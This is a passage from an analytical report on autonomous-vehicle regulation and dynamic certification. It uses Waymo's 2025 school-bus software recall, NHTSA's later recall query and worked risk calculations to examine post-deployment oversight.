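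California's powers after deployment come closest to dynamic certification. When its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, it removed one kind of road from the permitted uses and left the others. Since July 2026, a state law that predates the blackout has also let police issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass the notice on to the department. The same law requires companies to direct their cars away from an area when emergency officials tell them to. This requirement and the rule about answering emergency services within 30 seconds should help in another blackout. They would help less in a jam like the one on 4 July, because a car surrounded by other stationary cars cannot leave when told to.

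European rules provide an earlier chance to find faults, especially in updates. UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires makers to determine whether an update affects an approved feature. If it does, they may need to have the approval extended before they release the update. In the US federal system, Waymo can install new driving software without asking NHTSA first, so the process for correcting faults in service has to work well.

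### Waymo's school-bus recall

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. Other drivers must generally stop until the bus turns off the lights and retracts the sign, because a child may be crossing the road.

In August 2025, Waymo produced a software release that changed how its cars predicted the intentions of others on the road. An older feature kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive it past the bus to clear the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, states that the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the change.

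The first known case occurred on 22 September, about a week after Waymo widely installed the release. The car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports.

Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. On 30 October, the company decided to release a fix without waiting for its next regular update, and by 17 November, 56 days after the first known case, all affected cars had it. On 10 December, the company filed a recall covering 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the new software. Waymo reported no collisions.

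This was fast compared with a recall that requires owners to visit a garage, but the cars continued to drive near schools while Waymo worked on the fix. The Austin school district in Texas documented 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving while buses pick up and drop off children. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Axios reported that the company declined to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

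There was already some reason to doubt this. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, a lawyer for the district wrote that five of the violations happened after Waymo reassured the district about its updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software, since installation took until 17 November. Waymo later tested two of its cars for four hours with seven buses the district provided, but a district official said two or three more violations followed.

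The violation on 12 January 2026 occurred after every affected car had received the fix. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", although the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out.

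The November update changed how the car weighed staying still against clearing the road, but it could not have corrected the remote agent's answer. A safety case would need a separate claim for each of these two causes, with tests of the remote agents as evidence for the second.

Five other vehicles passed the bus that morning, so replacing robotaxis with human drivers would not have removed the danger. But Waymo could have kept its cars away from schools for a few hours a day, at fairly low cost, until it had evidence that the fix worked. A regulator using dynamic certification could have withdrawn permission to drive near schools during those hours and let the rest of the service continue.

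### Whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, a formal review of whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing, most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but the total number is hidden in the filing. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

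The violations therefore continued, but the fix may still have prevented many. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and nearly a year passed between the replacement and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following ten months of school. Sixty per cent of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly count would have fallen from 10 to 3. If the cars also met more school buses each month in the later period, the rate per bus would have fallen by even more than the monthly count.

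A lower violation rate would be an improvement but would not show that the remedy was adequate. To judge that, NHTSA needs the number of school buses the cars encountered and the cause of each violation. If most of the later cases came from wrong answers by remote agents, Waymo would have fixed the original fault but left another in place. If the cars were still trying to clear the road for the bus, the fix would have failed.

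Waymo says in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and acts on it. Even a complete absence of violations would be more informative with a count of the stopped school buses the cars had met. By the formula for test miles, the cars would have to meet about 15,000 of them without a violation to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they pass fewer than 1 in 5,000. NHTSA's query is still open, and the agency has not concluded that the remedy was inadequate.

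### Objections to learning in service

One objection to approval that continues after deployment is that the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their proposal to drug approval, in which regulators first allow limited uses and gradually permit broader ones. But unlike participants in a drug trial, people near an autonomous car, such as children getting off a school bus, have not agreed to take part in testing it.

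Approving only a small fleet at first exposes fewer people to this risk, but it also provides evidence more slowly. Suppose an unknown defect causes one injury crash per 100,000 miles, each car drives 5,000 miles a month, and engineers need two weeks after the first crash to fix it. With 20 cars, the company should expect about half a crash during those two weeks. With 1,000 cars, it should expect 23. However, the small fleet would take a month on average to have its first crash, while the large one would take less than a day.

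The public also bears a risk when a regulator approves a machine once and never reviews it again, so the objection supports caution about expansion more than it supports a single approval. A regulator should first require strong evidence from tracks and simulation, and should not use public roads to discover faults that an inexpensive test would have found. It should also consider who benefits, since passengers accept some of the risk in exchange for a ride, but other people on the street may gain little.

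Developers also control most of the data. They choose which events to count and can examine recordings that nobody else has. In its recall report, Waymo listed 12 citations related to the fault up to 14 November, while the Austin district alone had documented 19 violations by 24 November. Because citations and documented violations are different measures, the gap is not evidence that Waymo hid anything, but it illustrates how much the choice of measure matters. A regulator could define the indicator as any time a car passes a bus with its stop arm out, and require the company to report how many buses its cars encountered.

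Independent records are the best protection against misleading company data. School buses in Austin have cameras that photograph vehicles passing their stop arms, so investigators do not have to rely on a robotaxi company's recordings. Few other situations are recorded independently. For a near miss on an empty street at night, the robotaxi's own data may be the only record. Britain's act makes it a crime for companies to give false or misleading information relevant to a vehicle's safety. This should help, but a regulator still has to discover that the information is false.

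Engineers may have to revisit the safety case after every update. If they repeated all their tests for each release, they would fix faults much more slowly. They can save time by tracing which claims a change affects and collecting new evidence only for those. Bloomfield and colleagues include a template for justifying changes, with claims about the change itself and how engineers deploy it.

The school-bus fault shows how easily this tracing can miss a problem. The release changed predictions about other vehicles, but the fault appeared in an older feature for staying out of their way. Engineers who looked only at what they had changed might not have tested that feature around school buses. They should now add school buses to the tests for every release, but the next unexpected interaction may involve something else.

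Installing an update on a few cars first offers some protection, provided those cars meet the situations that reveal its faults. Suppose a new fault makes a car pass 1 in every 200 stopped school buses. If the first cars meet only 50 stopped buses before the company installs the update everywhere, the chance that they reveal the fault is 1 − (199/200)⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to meet about 600. If the trial began during the summer holidays, the company might have to wait until schools reopened before installing the update on the remaining cars.
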